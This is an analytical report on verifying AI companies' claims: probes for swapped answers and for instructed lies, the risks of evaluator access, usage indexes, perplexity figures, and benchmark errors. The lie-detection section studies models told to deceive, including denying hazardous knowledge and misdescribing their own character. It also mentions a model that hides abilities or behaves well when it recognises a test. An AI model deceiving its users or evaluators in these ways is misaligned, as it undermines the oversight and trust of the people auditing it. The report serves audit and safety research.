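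### Catching a swapped answer

In the second task, the company cheats by returning the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor submitted. A lender might answer a query about a rejected woman with the approval its model gave to a similar man. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers. For each query, they picked a substitute that got the opposite answer from the model with similar confidence and otherwise resembled the original as closely as possible. The probe took the query and the reported response as input and predicted whether they belonged together.

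When the probe saw only the yes or no, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries. A single yes looks the same whether it is honest or swapped, so the probe would have had to learn what each model does to tell them apart. Adding the raw score behind the answer raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average. The last hidden layer added another 0.06, the middle one almost nothing, and the first one 0.05. The first layer is nearest the input, so it plausibly keeps traces of the substitute that later layers have lost.

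These gains raise the average AUROC to about 0.69 with full access, which is still a weak detector. That average includes probes trained on only one query point per model, which did little better than chance. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

How much the hidden layers help an auditor also depends on how carefully the company cheats. In another version of the test, the researchers chose the nearest input with the opposite answer, regardless of confidence. Those substitutes were borderline cases with raw scores close to zero, and an auditor could detect almost all of them from the raw score alone. A more careful company might forge the hidden-layer activations too. Goyal and colleagues think that would be harder than flipping an output, but they didn't test it. Their simulated company always hands over the genuine activations for the wrong input.

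### Detecting lies

The third task uses four language models with downloadable weights: Mistral 24B (24 billion parameters), Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. The transcripts come from Liars' Bench, an existing collection. A user asks whether a statement is true, and a system prompt, which the user doesn't see, tells the model to be truthful or to deceive. Llama confirmed that Bishkek is a city when told to be truthful, but said it is a type of Kyrgyz cuisine when told to deceive.

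A reply counts as a lie only if the model gave the wrong answer when instructed to and otherwise knew the right one. The probe received the question and the reply but not the system prompt. The table gives the largest probe's average AUROC across the four models.

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
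| The same, plus the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The same, plus five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Access to one hidden layer and 100 transcripts gave a score of 0.92, compared with 0.90 for 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers. The 0.90 includes word probabilities, which count as grey-box access in the levels above. The black-box score is 0.86. Deeper layers added little. Using a probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035, and logistic regression, a simple statistical method, did about as well as the best probes almost everywhere.

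The small set with a hidden layer averages higher than the large set without one, 0.92 to 0.90, only because of Qwen, where it scored 0.98 to 0.88. For Mistral the large set scored higher, 0.88 to 0.85, and for Gemma the two tied at 0.93. Without Qwen, the average slightly favours the large set. A trade-off between access and data that varies this much among four similar models is a poor basis for a general rule.

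The black-box score also comes from a very limited probe. Its only input was counts of the words and word fragments in the reply, compressed into 128 numbers, plus a measure of length, and it had no geographical knowledge to check the reply against. A person with an encyclopedia could catch almost all of these lies from the text alone. Access to hidden layers should help more with lies that nobody can look up, such as a false statement about the model's own intentions.

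The scores with hidden layers may be too high for a different reason. To record the hidden layers, the researchers ran each transcript through the model again with the system prompt included, so the layers could contain traces of the instruction to lie as well as of the lie. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and it is consistent with the probes' results on unfamiliar lies.

The researchers also tested the probes on three other kinds of lie from the same collection. In the first, a model denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question after the user had stated a harmful purpose. In the second, it picked a different answer to such a question from its usual one. In the third, it misdescribed its own character. With all the layers and 3,000 transcripts, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar lies to 0.67 on these. On the second kind, the probes for Llama and Mistral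 did no better than guessing, at 0.49 and 0.47.

With full access, increasing the training data from 100 to 3,000 transcripts lowered the average score on unfamiliar lies from about 0.70 to 0.67, while probes without hidden layers improved. But four of the eleven combinations of model and lie type gained from more data even with hidden layers. Goyal and colleagues suspect that a probe with rich data fits too closely to the lies it was trained on. If so, an auditor would do better to collect more varied lies than more of the same kind.

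### How far this carries to frontier audits

The first two tasks used networks with three hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 neurons. The third used real language models, but on benchmark questions with known answers. The researchers could label every lie because they had already checked what each model knew. Nobody has such labels for a frontier model that may be hiding an ability or behaving well because it recognises a test. Even with full access to the hidden layers, an auditor would need examples of the behaviour to train a probe to find it.

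An auditor also cannot draw the curves for a closed model before negotiating access to it, because drawing them requires every level of access, which only the company has. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge this and hope that trends from open models will inform the negotiation. The differences between Qwen and Mistral are a reason for caution, and the researchers warn that an access rule calibrated on one model may not suit another.

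The experiment also uses "compute" more narrowly than most frontier tests do, to mean the size of the probe. In the UK AI Security Institute's cyber test, the larger budget let the tested model itself do more work. The experiment found that compute hardly matters for detecting lies, but it did not test budgets of that kind.

A high AUROC can also mislead when the behaviour is rare. Roughly half the transcripts in the lie-detection data were lies. A probe with an AUROC of 0.98 might catch 90 percent of lies while wrongly flagging 5 percent of honest replies. If only one of 1,000 replies were a lie, the probe would flag about 50 honest replies and probably the lie, and someone would have to read every flagged reply.

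The broader finding, that the audit question determines which resource matters, is better supported. A fairness gap appears in a model's outputs, so an auditor needs more queries to measure it, whatever the model's size. A single yes or no doesn't show which input produced it, even if the model is large. Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and compute together for each type of audit. They suggest extending the method to internal documents, logs and the length of an audit. Those would be more informative for checking published test results, but the paper gives no figures for any of them.

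### What deeper access puts at risk

The benefit of access is only half of the negotiation. Hurel and colleagues published their account of the risks in May 2026, after three workshops with people from AI companies, evaluation groups, government and cybersecurity. Google supported the project. The report covers closed models and names seven risks:

- theft of a working copy of the model
- capability reconstruction, in which someone learns enough about the training to build a similar model
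- tampering with the model
- bypassing its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen login credentials
- access that stays open after the evaluation has ended

Harmful use of the model, which the report calls weaponisation, is a possible outcome of any of these.

The report's Access–Risk Matrix rates eight kinds of access against these risks. "High" means the access is a primary way to carry out the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means it helps meaningfully, and "low" means it contributes little. Four of the eight rows are most relevant to the checks described so far.

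| Access | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries and reading outputs | Medium | Low | Not rated | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading model internals | High | Medium | Not rated | Medium | High | Not rated |
| Changing model internals | Medium | Not rated | High | High | Medium | High |
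| Evaluation data and results | Not rated | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Not rated |

Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access overall, and queries and evaluation data among the least risky. This favours recomputing a company's score from its records, which requires only evaluation data. They rate evaluation data as high risk in only one respect, the accidental exposure of sensitive findings and methods, and a company can remove hazardous details before it shares a list of runs.

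The ratings describe how an attack might work, not how likely it is. The authors call them indicative and say that some of the threats are hypothetical. Many of their examples didn't involve evaluators. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have trained its models on answers from mass queries to OpenAI's models, which doesn't require an evaluator's access. Bypassing safeguards through queries also has a high rating, but any customer of a released model can try that. Evaluators add to the risk mostly because they get early access and versions with fewer safeguards.

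Meta's LLaMA is a closer example. In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers unrestricted access to the model's files, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The leak is a good argument against sending weights to outsiders, but a weaker one against letting them study a model that stays on the company's servers.

The safeguards in the RUSI report are mostly meant for that second arrangement. Developers would run secure computing environments from which nobody can export files, limit each evaluator's access to what the task requires, and set login credentials to expire automatically. Developers and evaluators would share responsibility for logging sessions, screening staff and deleting data afterwards. Contracts would require evaluators to report a dangerous capability to the developer within a set number of hours and would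 protect good-faith research from liability.

These measures take staff time, and companies may not have people with the right experience. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* notes that some secure environments require every party to be online at once, and that privacy-preserving tools are not yet efficient enough for large computations. It still expects that companies can manage the risks, partly because other industries already use escorted visits, temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms. Neither source estimates how much a given safeguard reduces the risks. Hurel and colleagues want future evaluations to collect that evidence.

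The lie-detection experiment suggests that a compromise could require less access than either paper's categories imply. The probe did not need the model's weights. For each reply and each layer, the researchers averaged the activations over the reply and compressed as many as 8,192 numbers into 256. With 3,000 transcripts and the hidden layer nearest the output, logistic regression scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on the compressed numbers and between 0.99 and 1.00 on the uncompressed numbers.

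A company could do the same on its own servers and send an evaluator 256 numbers per reply. This would probably reveal far less than the weights, although the RUSI matrix puts both under reading internals, which it rates as a high risk for theft. But the evaluator would have to trust the company to compute the numbers from the right reply, and the probes for swapped answers often missed them even when they used every layer.

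## The Anthropic Economic Index and other data that companies publish about their own systems

Companies also publish statistics on how people use their models. Outsiders have to trust these much as they have to trust compressed activations, because the company calculates them from records it does not release.

The Anthropic Economic Index is a recurring data release that shows what kinds of work people do with Claude, Anthropic's model. Anthropic launched it in February 2025 and put the tables online for anyone to use. "We'd love more eyes on this problem," said Deep Ganguli, who leads the company's societal impacts team, in Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy*.

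### From a conversation to a percentage

For the first edition, Anthropic sampled about a million conversations over seven days and kept the ones about work. Clio, a system that uses Claude to read and summarise other Claude conversations, matches each one to a task in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what each occupation involves. The most common task in November 2025 was modifying software to correct errors, which made up 6 percent of conversations on Claude.ai.

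Claude also labels how the user and the model worked together. Anthropic counts two labels as automation: "directive", when the user hands over a task with little further discussion, and "feedback loop", when the user mostly returns with corrections. It counts task iteration, learning and validation as augmentation. Clio then drops groups of conversations that are too small or might identify someone, and Anthropic publishes only counts and shares for the rest, not the conversations themselves.

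The January 2026 edition of the Anthropic Economic Index classified 52 percent of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 as augmentation and 45 percent as automation. An outsider can check these totals by adding up the labels in the released table, and can also disagree with the grouping. Automation combines directive conversations, which made up 32 percent of the total, with feedback loops, which made up about 13 percent. One of Anthropic's examples of a feedback loop is a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual, which looks at least as much like collaboration as delegation. If feedback loops count as augmentation, the split becomes about 65 percent augmentation and 32 percent automation.

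Outsiders can't check whether Claude chose the right labels. With 100,000 independent conversations, the standard error of a share near one half is √(0.25/100,000), or 0.16 percentage points, so chance hardly matters. Labelling errors could matter much more. Suppose, with invented error rates, that Claude correctly labels 80 percent of the automated conversations and wrongly labels 5 percent of the others as automated. If the true share of automation is *a*, the published share is 0.80*a* + 0.05(1 − *a*). A published 45 percent would then mean a true share of 53 percent, and automation would be more common than augmentation. To measure the real error rates, outsiders would need a sample of the conversations and people to read them.

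Anthropic has run some checks itself. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), the Index's founding paper, compared two ways of assigning work to occupations, one using individual conversations and the other using Clio's clusters of similar conversations. The results were similar for many questions, such as how much each occupational group uses Claude. This is reassuring about the effect of aggregation, but Anthropic's own system produced both sets of results, so the comparison would not reveal an error common to both.

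Since January 2026, Claude has also rated each sampled conversation for complexity, skill level, purpose, autonomy and success. Anthropic reports that these ratings point in the same direction as external benchmarks. The success rating is probably the hardest to trust, because Claude judges success from a transcript that may end before the user finds out whether, for example, the code works.

### Six editions in sixteen months

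At the launch, Anthropic planned a follow-up every six months, according to Axios. The publication dates of the first five editions come from Anthropic's dataset page (2025), and the sample dates come from file names and the reports.

| Edition | Published | Days since previous edition | Period sampled | Days from end of sample to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 Feb 2025 | – | January 2025 | – |
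| Second | 27 Mar 2025 | 45 | March 2025 | – |
| Third | 15 Sept 2025 | 172 | 4–11 Aug 2025 | 35 |
| Fourth | 15 Jan 2026 | 122 | 13–20 Nov 2025 | 56 |
| Fifth | 24 Mar 2026 | 68 | 5–12 Feb 2026 | 40 |
| Sixth | 26 June 2026 | 94 | April and May 2026 | 26 |

The average interval between editions is 100 days, a little over half of the six months Anthropic had announced, and no interval reached six months. The pace has since slowed. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic's dashboard for the Index still listed 26 June as its last update. On 25 November, 152 days after the sixth edition, Anthropic's economics page featured several newer studies but no seventh edition, though six months had not yet passed.

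The fourth edition took the longest to appear. Its sample ended four days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, so by publication day customers had spent 52 days using a model that the data didn't cover. The delay matters less for a usage survey than for a safety test, since release decisions don't depend on the Index. But usage can change quickly. The automated share on Claude.ai had fallen four percentage points in the three months before that sample.

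### Comparing one edition with the next

The first edition reported 57 percent augmentation and 43 percent automation. The fourth edition gives the same month, January 2025, as 56 and 41 percent. The figures probably differ because the later ones include conversations that fit neither category, since the two editions agree within rounding when those are excluded. A reader who compares the first edition's 43 percent with the fourth edition's 45 percent would conclude that automation grew by two points in ten months, but it grew by four points when both months are measured on the fourth edition's basis.

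The Claude model in use and the version of Clio also differ between releases, according to *aieconindex*, Charles Coverdale's software package for working with the Index. If a new version of Clio labels borderline conversations differently, the shares can change even if people use Claude the same way as before.

The mix of products also makes the data harder to interpret. Anthropic now also sells Claude Code, for programming, and Cowork, for longer office tasks. If programmers move from the website to Claude Code, coding's share of website use falls, however much they use Claude overall. That may explain part of the drop in computer and mathematical tasks on Claude.ai, from 40 percent in March 2025 to 34 percent in November. A "conversation" also means something different in each product. According to Anthropic's June 2026 edition, people who write a blog post or article in chat or Cowork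 typically go through 13 rounds with Claude, while the median Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt.

The June edition also replaced seven-day samples with continuous sampling, and its results show how much the choice of days can matter. Personal use in chat and Cowork rises from about 35 percent on weekdays to just under 50 percent at weekends. A seven-day sample averages out that difference, but a seasonal event can still skew it. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May, so a one-week sample from mid-April would have overstated how often people usually ask Claude about tax.

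Something similar may have happened in August 2025, when automation overtook augmentation on Claude.ai for the first time, by 49 to 47 percent. Anthropic suggested in the third edition that users were increasingly handing over whole tasks. In November augmentation was ahead again, and Anthropic wrote in the fourth edition that the August spike had overstated how quickly automation was growing.

Editions in a matching format allow more ambitious calculations. The third and fourth both report each US state's usage relative to its working-age population, *U*, which equals 1 if the state uses Claude exactly in proportion. Anthropic estimated how quickly the differences between states shrink with the equation

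ln *U*(now) = α + β ln *U*(three months earlier)

and got β ≈ 0.77. At that rate, half of a state's gap, measured in logarithms, disappears in ln 0.5 / ln 0.77 = 2.65 quarters, or about eight months. For technologies that spread in the twentieth century, Anthropic takes β = 0.99, which gives 17 years. Anyone can rerun the regression from the two tables and ask whether one three-month change can support it. Random errors in the August figures would push β below 1 on their own, because a state whose usage the sample understated in August would seem to catch up in November. Anthropic calls this simple estimate naive, gives a range of two to five years until usage is equal, and says it can't rule out much slower convergence.

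### Whether faster releases weaken scrutiny

One argument against frequent releases is that 45 or 68 days is too short for most academic papers, so a critique may appear when Anthropic and the press have moved on to newer figures. Anthropic also chooses what to measure, and nearly every edition introduced something new: countries and business customers in September 2025, the five ratings in January 2026, and a classification of Claude's outputs in June. Outsiders have to learn each new measure before they can criticise it, and they have no earlier data to compare it with.

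But Anthropic keeps past releases in the same repository, and *aieconindex* lets users stay on one release so that their results remain reproducible. Frequent releases also expose mistakes sooner. If Anthropic had kept to a six-month schedule, the fourth edition would have come out in mid-March 2026, and the misleading picture from August would have gone uncorrected for another 59 days.

At least two outside works can be dated against the Index's editions. Sample output in Coverdale's documentation dates from 28 April 2026, 35 days after the fifth edition and 59 days before the sixth. The package mainly makes the tables easier to use, but it also lists their limitations, including that nobody outside Anthropic can audit how Clio assigns conversations to clusters. *The Delegation Divide*, a paper from October 2026, came out more than three months after the sixth edition and before any seventh.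 It estimates how far AI agents could take over the tasks of different occupations. It compares the results by country with usage figures from the Index, and the predicted adoption gap didn't appear. The paper doesn't test the Index's accuracy.

Both works therefore appeared in time, but neither could check the labels because the conversations were unavailable, and they would still have been unavailable on a slower schedule. On this evidence, the faster releases have helped scrutiny more than they have hurt it, though two works are a small sample.

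The benefit depends on a stable format, which Anthropic has not always provided. It reorganised the files between the second and third editions and again for the sixth, and Coverdale had to adapt the package to the new monthly tables. More seriously, a change of method can look like a change in the economy. Statistical agencies often address this by applying the old and new methods to the same period and publishing both results. Anthropic could do the same each time it changes Clio, without revealing any conversations.

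To check the labels, outsiders could read a sample of conversations under the kind of secure arrangement that Hurel and colleagues describe for model access, but many users would object to strangers reading their chats. A less intrusive option is to have both Clio and human readers label conversations that users have agreed to share, then compare the labels. Volunteers may not be typical users, but the comparison would give a first estimate of Clio's error rates.

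### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, a measure of its own research. According to the index, Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic disclosed that its own models made the ratings.

A Claude model might be too generous when it rates Claude. *The Delegation Divide* had two Claude models apply the same rules to 18,796 work tasks, and it shows how much the choice of rater can matter. The headline figure was 35.3 percent with Sonnet's ratings and 51.4 percent with Haiku's. When the paper repeated the question for 100 tasks, Sonnet gave the same answer for 95 percent of them and Haiku for 87 percent, so chance doesn't explain the difference, though a consistent rater can still give ratings that are too high.

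Generous ratings, however, would not easily explain the rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent. The February figure includes any work the rater wrongly credited to Claude, so false credit that month was under 1 percent. If the rater applied the same standards to similar work in August, false credit would have added about as little then. But the work probably changed, since agents took on longer tasks and left longer records, and a rater that was strict with short records might be lenient with long ones. Outsiders would need human ratings of the same work from both months to settle this. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR later examined AI's effect on research inside Anthropic, but the company redacted some of the findings behind METR's conclusions.

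The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of rater. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026) reported that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, or about 86 percent of all hours. In the same month, Claude led 26 percent of the research. Both figures can be correct because an agent can spend many hours on work that a person directs, and the hours include work other than research. But a company that publishes only one of them can make its automation look either nearly complete or still modest.

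More detailed records would let outsiders test such claims. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI and Google released about their internal use of AI to argue that progress on real work is slower than popular forecasts imply. In OpenAI's data, the length of tasks that its models complete with 80 percent reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts predicted. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, and says that the company has not released data of the same detail and quality.

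### OpenAI's perplexity figures

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which OpenAI released on 22 November 2026, gives scores for the company's base models going back to GPT-3.5. A base model is one that has only been through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants AI companies to adopt these scores as a common measure of progress.

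Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and records the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does this for every token in a text and averages the negative logarithms:

*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the correct *i*-th token. *L* is the log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, and the perplexity is e^*L*. If a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, *L* is (0.11 + 0.69 + 2.30)/3, or 1.03, and the perplexity is 2.8. Lower values are better, and a perfect predictor would have an *L* of zero.

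OpenAI tests its models on a fixed sample of its own code, which it kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki reports that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These scores correspond to typical (geometric mean) probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 percent for the correct token.

Outsiders responded within days. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, commented the same day, and METR published a re-analysis two days later. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 13 models by release date, leaving out an unreleased internal one. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the new rate, the typical probability that a model assigns to the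 correct token grows by 17 percent a year, compared with 2 percent before.

There are several reasons to be careful with the factor of seven. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, reports that GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from February 2025, scored about the same as GPT-5.5 from April 2026. OpenAI could therefore reach that level more than a year earlier, and part of the flat stretch probably reflects its decision to release smaller models in between. Raschka would like to see the same scores plotted against training compute, which would help separate the effect of bigger models from that of better methods. Thezvi also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, and that OpenAI admits its sample of held-out code is small.

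OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and critics also aren't sure that the published scores correct for this. Suppose the negative logarithms for a file of 1,000 bytes add up to 250. If the tokenizer cuts the file into 250 tokens, the log-perplexity is 1.00. If it cuts the file into 200 longer tokens, the log-perplexity is 1.25, although the model predicts the file equally well. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and usually produces fewer tokens, so without a correction, the models from GPT-4o on would look worse relative to GPT-4 than they are. That would hide some of the progress before 2026 and exaggerate the acceleration. It would not explain the fall during 2026, provided OpenAI kept the same tokenizer through that year.

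Bits per byte avoids the problem by dividing the total by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens. In the example, this gives 250/(1,000 × ln 2), or 0.36, for both tokenizers. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggested this measure for comparisons between companies when Microsoft published its own score. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft had tested its model MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's code and got 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies use the same tokenizer, so the scores are directly comparable. Microsoft's result shows that someone outside OpenAI can run the test, but it doesn't verify any of OpenAI's scores. Suleyman also acknowledged that Microsoft's access to the test text was a special case.

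Other outsiders can refit the curve but can't recompute any of its points. For that, they would need the test code and grey-box access to each base model. Even then, the scores wouldn't show why progress sped up. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power and only partly to automation. Checking that claim would require the company's research records.

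Verification will matter more if companies adopt Pachocki's proposal to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not exceed them until they can monitor their models better. Perplexity alone would be a poor limit. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores, although OpenAI's models improved greatly between the two, almost entirely through later stages of training. A company near its limit could shift its effort to those stages and keep improving its models without changing their scores.

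Several commentators called on Anthropic to publish its own scores, and thezvi agreed but pointed to a legal obstacle. Anthropic had just listed its shares, and until 14 December it was in a quiet period, which restricts what a newly listed company may say. Investors could also ask why the scores were missing from the listing documents.

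## Benchmark errors found after the scores were published

In the invented case from the beginning, the company could count its 62 passes correctly and still mislead readers if the benchmark were faulty. An outsider who reran the same tasks with the same grader would get about 62 again, so finding the error requires reading the tasks and checking whether the grader accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. The large audits of three well-known benchmarks came only after companies had been quoting scores on them for months or years.

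### SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from a real report of a bug or missing feature that the project's programmers have since resolved. The model gets the report and the old code and writes its own fix without seeing the tests used to grade it. The fix must pass all of these tests. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved, and the rest check that nothing else has broken.

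SWE-bench grades a model's fix with tests that the project's programmers wrote to check their own fix, so a different fix can be equally good and still fail. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) credits Tao Lin with first pointing out many of the benchmark's problems. OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 of the tasks, three to a task, and removed the 68.3 percent in which at least one developer saw a serious flaw. OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators chose 500 of the remaining tasks and released them on 13 August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 33.2 percent on the new set, compared with 16 percent on the old one.

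By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible, OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) reported that 82 of these tasks (59.4 percent) had tests or descriptions so flawed that even a very capable model or person would find the task extremely difficult or impossible.

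In one task, the model has to make a tool called pyreverse show Python type hints in its diagrams. The hidden test file begins by importing a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses a different function name fails. In another task, the original programmers had fixed three faults at once, and the tests cover all three, but the model is given a description of only one. OpenAI found 49 tasks like the first, whose tests are too narrow, and 26 like the second.

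OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 often failed, and a faulty test is a common reason for failing, so the 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4 percent of all 500, which is a minimum if OpenAI's reviewers were right. Tests that reject correct solutions are probably rare among the 362 unaudited tasks, since o3 passed those consistently. But tests that accept wrong solutions would be easy to miss there, because they make a task easier to pass.

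The scores stood for 559 days, or about 18 months. One reason may be that faulty tests are harder to notice while models are weak. If a model fails all 82 flawed tasks, they make up a quarter of its failures when it scores 33 percent overall, but 86 percent when it scores 80.9 percent. Anyone who reads a few of the failures at the higher score will probably notice the faulty tests.

The tasks, tests and original fixes were public, and OpenAI had released its reviewers' notes from 2024. Outsiders therefore had the data but lacked the labour, since reviewing 138 tasks at least six times each takes at least 828 reviews. Within two months of Verified's release, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) reported in *SWE-Bench+* that many passing solutions to the original benchmark had copied a fix given in the task text or passed only because the tests were weak, and that Verified had similar problems.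 Those errors make scores too high, whereas narrow tests make them too low. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, also reviewed the benchmark and labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

OpenAI also found contamination, which it had predicted in 2024 because the tasks come from public code. To test for this, it used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns about each task. All three reproduced details of some tasks or their fixes. Given only a task's number, Gemini reproduced parts of the task's description and fix word for word.

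Contamination makes narrow tests more misleading, since a model that has memorized the original fix can reproduce the names the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which accounted for 6.2 percentage points of its score. In one case, its written reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the task did not state, along with the software version that introduced it. OpenAI competes on this benchmark and had an interest in explaining why scores had stalled, but anyone can look up the tasks it describes.

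### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. It withdrew the recommendation about five months later, in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that roughly 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken.

This time OpenAI started with the whole public set. An automated filter read the tasks, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then inspected each flagged task, ran its tests and studied the failures, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken. The two counts are 27.4 and 34.1 percent of the benchmark, and the estimate of 30 percent lies between them. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share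 could be higher.

The best model had passed 80.3 percent of the tasks, which seems too high if the estimate of broken tasks is right. Part of the explanation is that some broken tasks are too easy. For 9.4 percent of the benchmark, the engineers most often chose weak tests, which let an incomplete fix pass, as the main fault. Another 24.7 percent had other faults. If no model could pass those tasks, the highest possible score would be about 75 percent, so the best model must have passed some of them, perhaps by guessing the unstated requirement or by already knowing the answer.

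The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which publishes rankings of models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, reports in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it reran models on all 731 tasks with the same scaffold and found bugs in the software that runs the tests. Using the same scaffold made the comparison between models fairer, but it can't correct faulty tests.

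### FrontierMath

Epoch launched FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, on 8 November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped create it, and Epoch keeps nearly all of the problems secret. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, and Epoch's software automatically checks that answer against a stored one. If the stored answer is wrong, the software marks correct answers as wrong.

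Epoch's estimate of FrontierMath's error rate rose sharply after launch. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* at launch that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. In May 2026, Epoch announced on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June 2026, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch had corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, a total of 42 percent.

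The first reviewers probably missed most of the errors. If 42 percent of the problems were faulty, a random sample of 20 would contain about eight faulty ones, so chance can't easily explain the low first estimate. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that all the corrected scores are higher but the ranking of models is similar.

Correcting a benchmark can greatly change a single model's score. GPT-5.5 scored about 35 percent on Tier 4, the hardest part, before the correction and 72.5 percent after it, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a company blog that draws on secondary leaderboards. The correction could account for almost all of the increase. Tier 4 originally had 48 secret problems, so a score of 35 percent means GPT-5.5 solved about 17. If it had failed all 19 faulty problems and then solved the 12 that Epoch corrected,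 it would have solved 29 of the remaining 41, or 71 percent. Chance differences between runs, or different settings, would have to explain the rest.

| Benchmark | In use from | Errors announced | Time between | Faulty tasks found | Tasks outsiders could read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 13 Aug 2024 | 23 Feb 2026 | 559 days | 82, among 138 of the 500 | All 500 |
| SWE-bench Pro, public set | Recommended by OpenAI 23 Feb 2026 | July 2026 | About 5 months | 200 to 249 of 731 | All 731 |
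| FrontierMath | 8 Nov 2024 | 12 June 2026 | 581 days | 147 of 350 | 5 at launch, later 12 |

Anyone could read SWE-bench Verified, yet its errors lasted almost as long as those in FrontierMath. Publishing the questions evidently doesn't ensure that anyone checks them thoroughly. But researchers could publish criticism of SWE-bench Verified in the meantime, and they can now examine OpenAI's examples themselves. With FrontierMath, they have to take Epoch's word for nearly all of the 135 corrections.

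### Secret questions and unequal access

Contamination is the main reason for keeping questions secret, and the SWE-bench tasks show that the risk is real. Secrecy also lets evaluators compare new models with old ones without wondering which were trained on the questions. However, only the owner and the people it chooses can check a secret set for mistakes.

OpenAI was one of the few that could look at FrontierMath's problems. It had paid for 300 problems and owned them. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this, and received it shortly before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024. OpenAI reported that o3 scored roughly 25 percent on FrontierMath. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems didn't know who was paying. In the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a commenter called the arrangement an obvious conflict of interest, and participants discussed asking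 OpenAI for a written account of how it had used the data.

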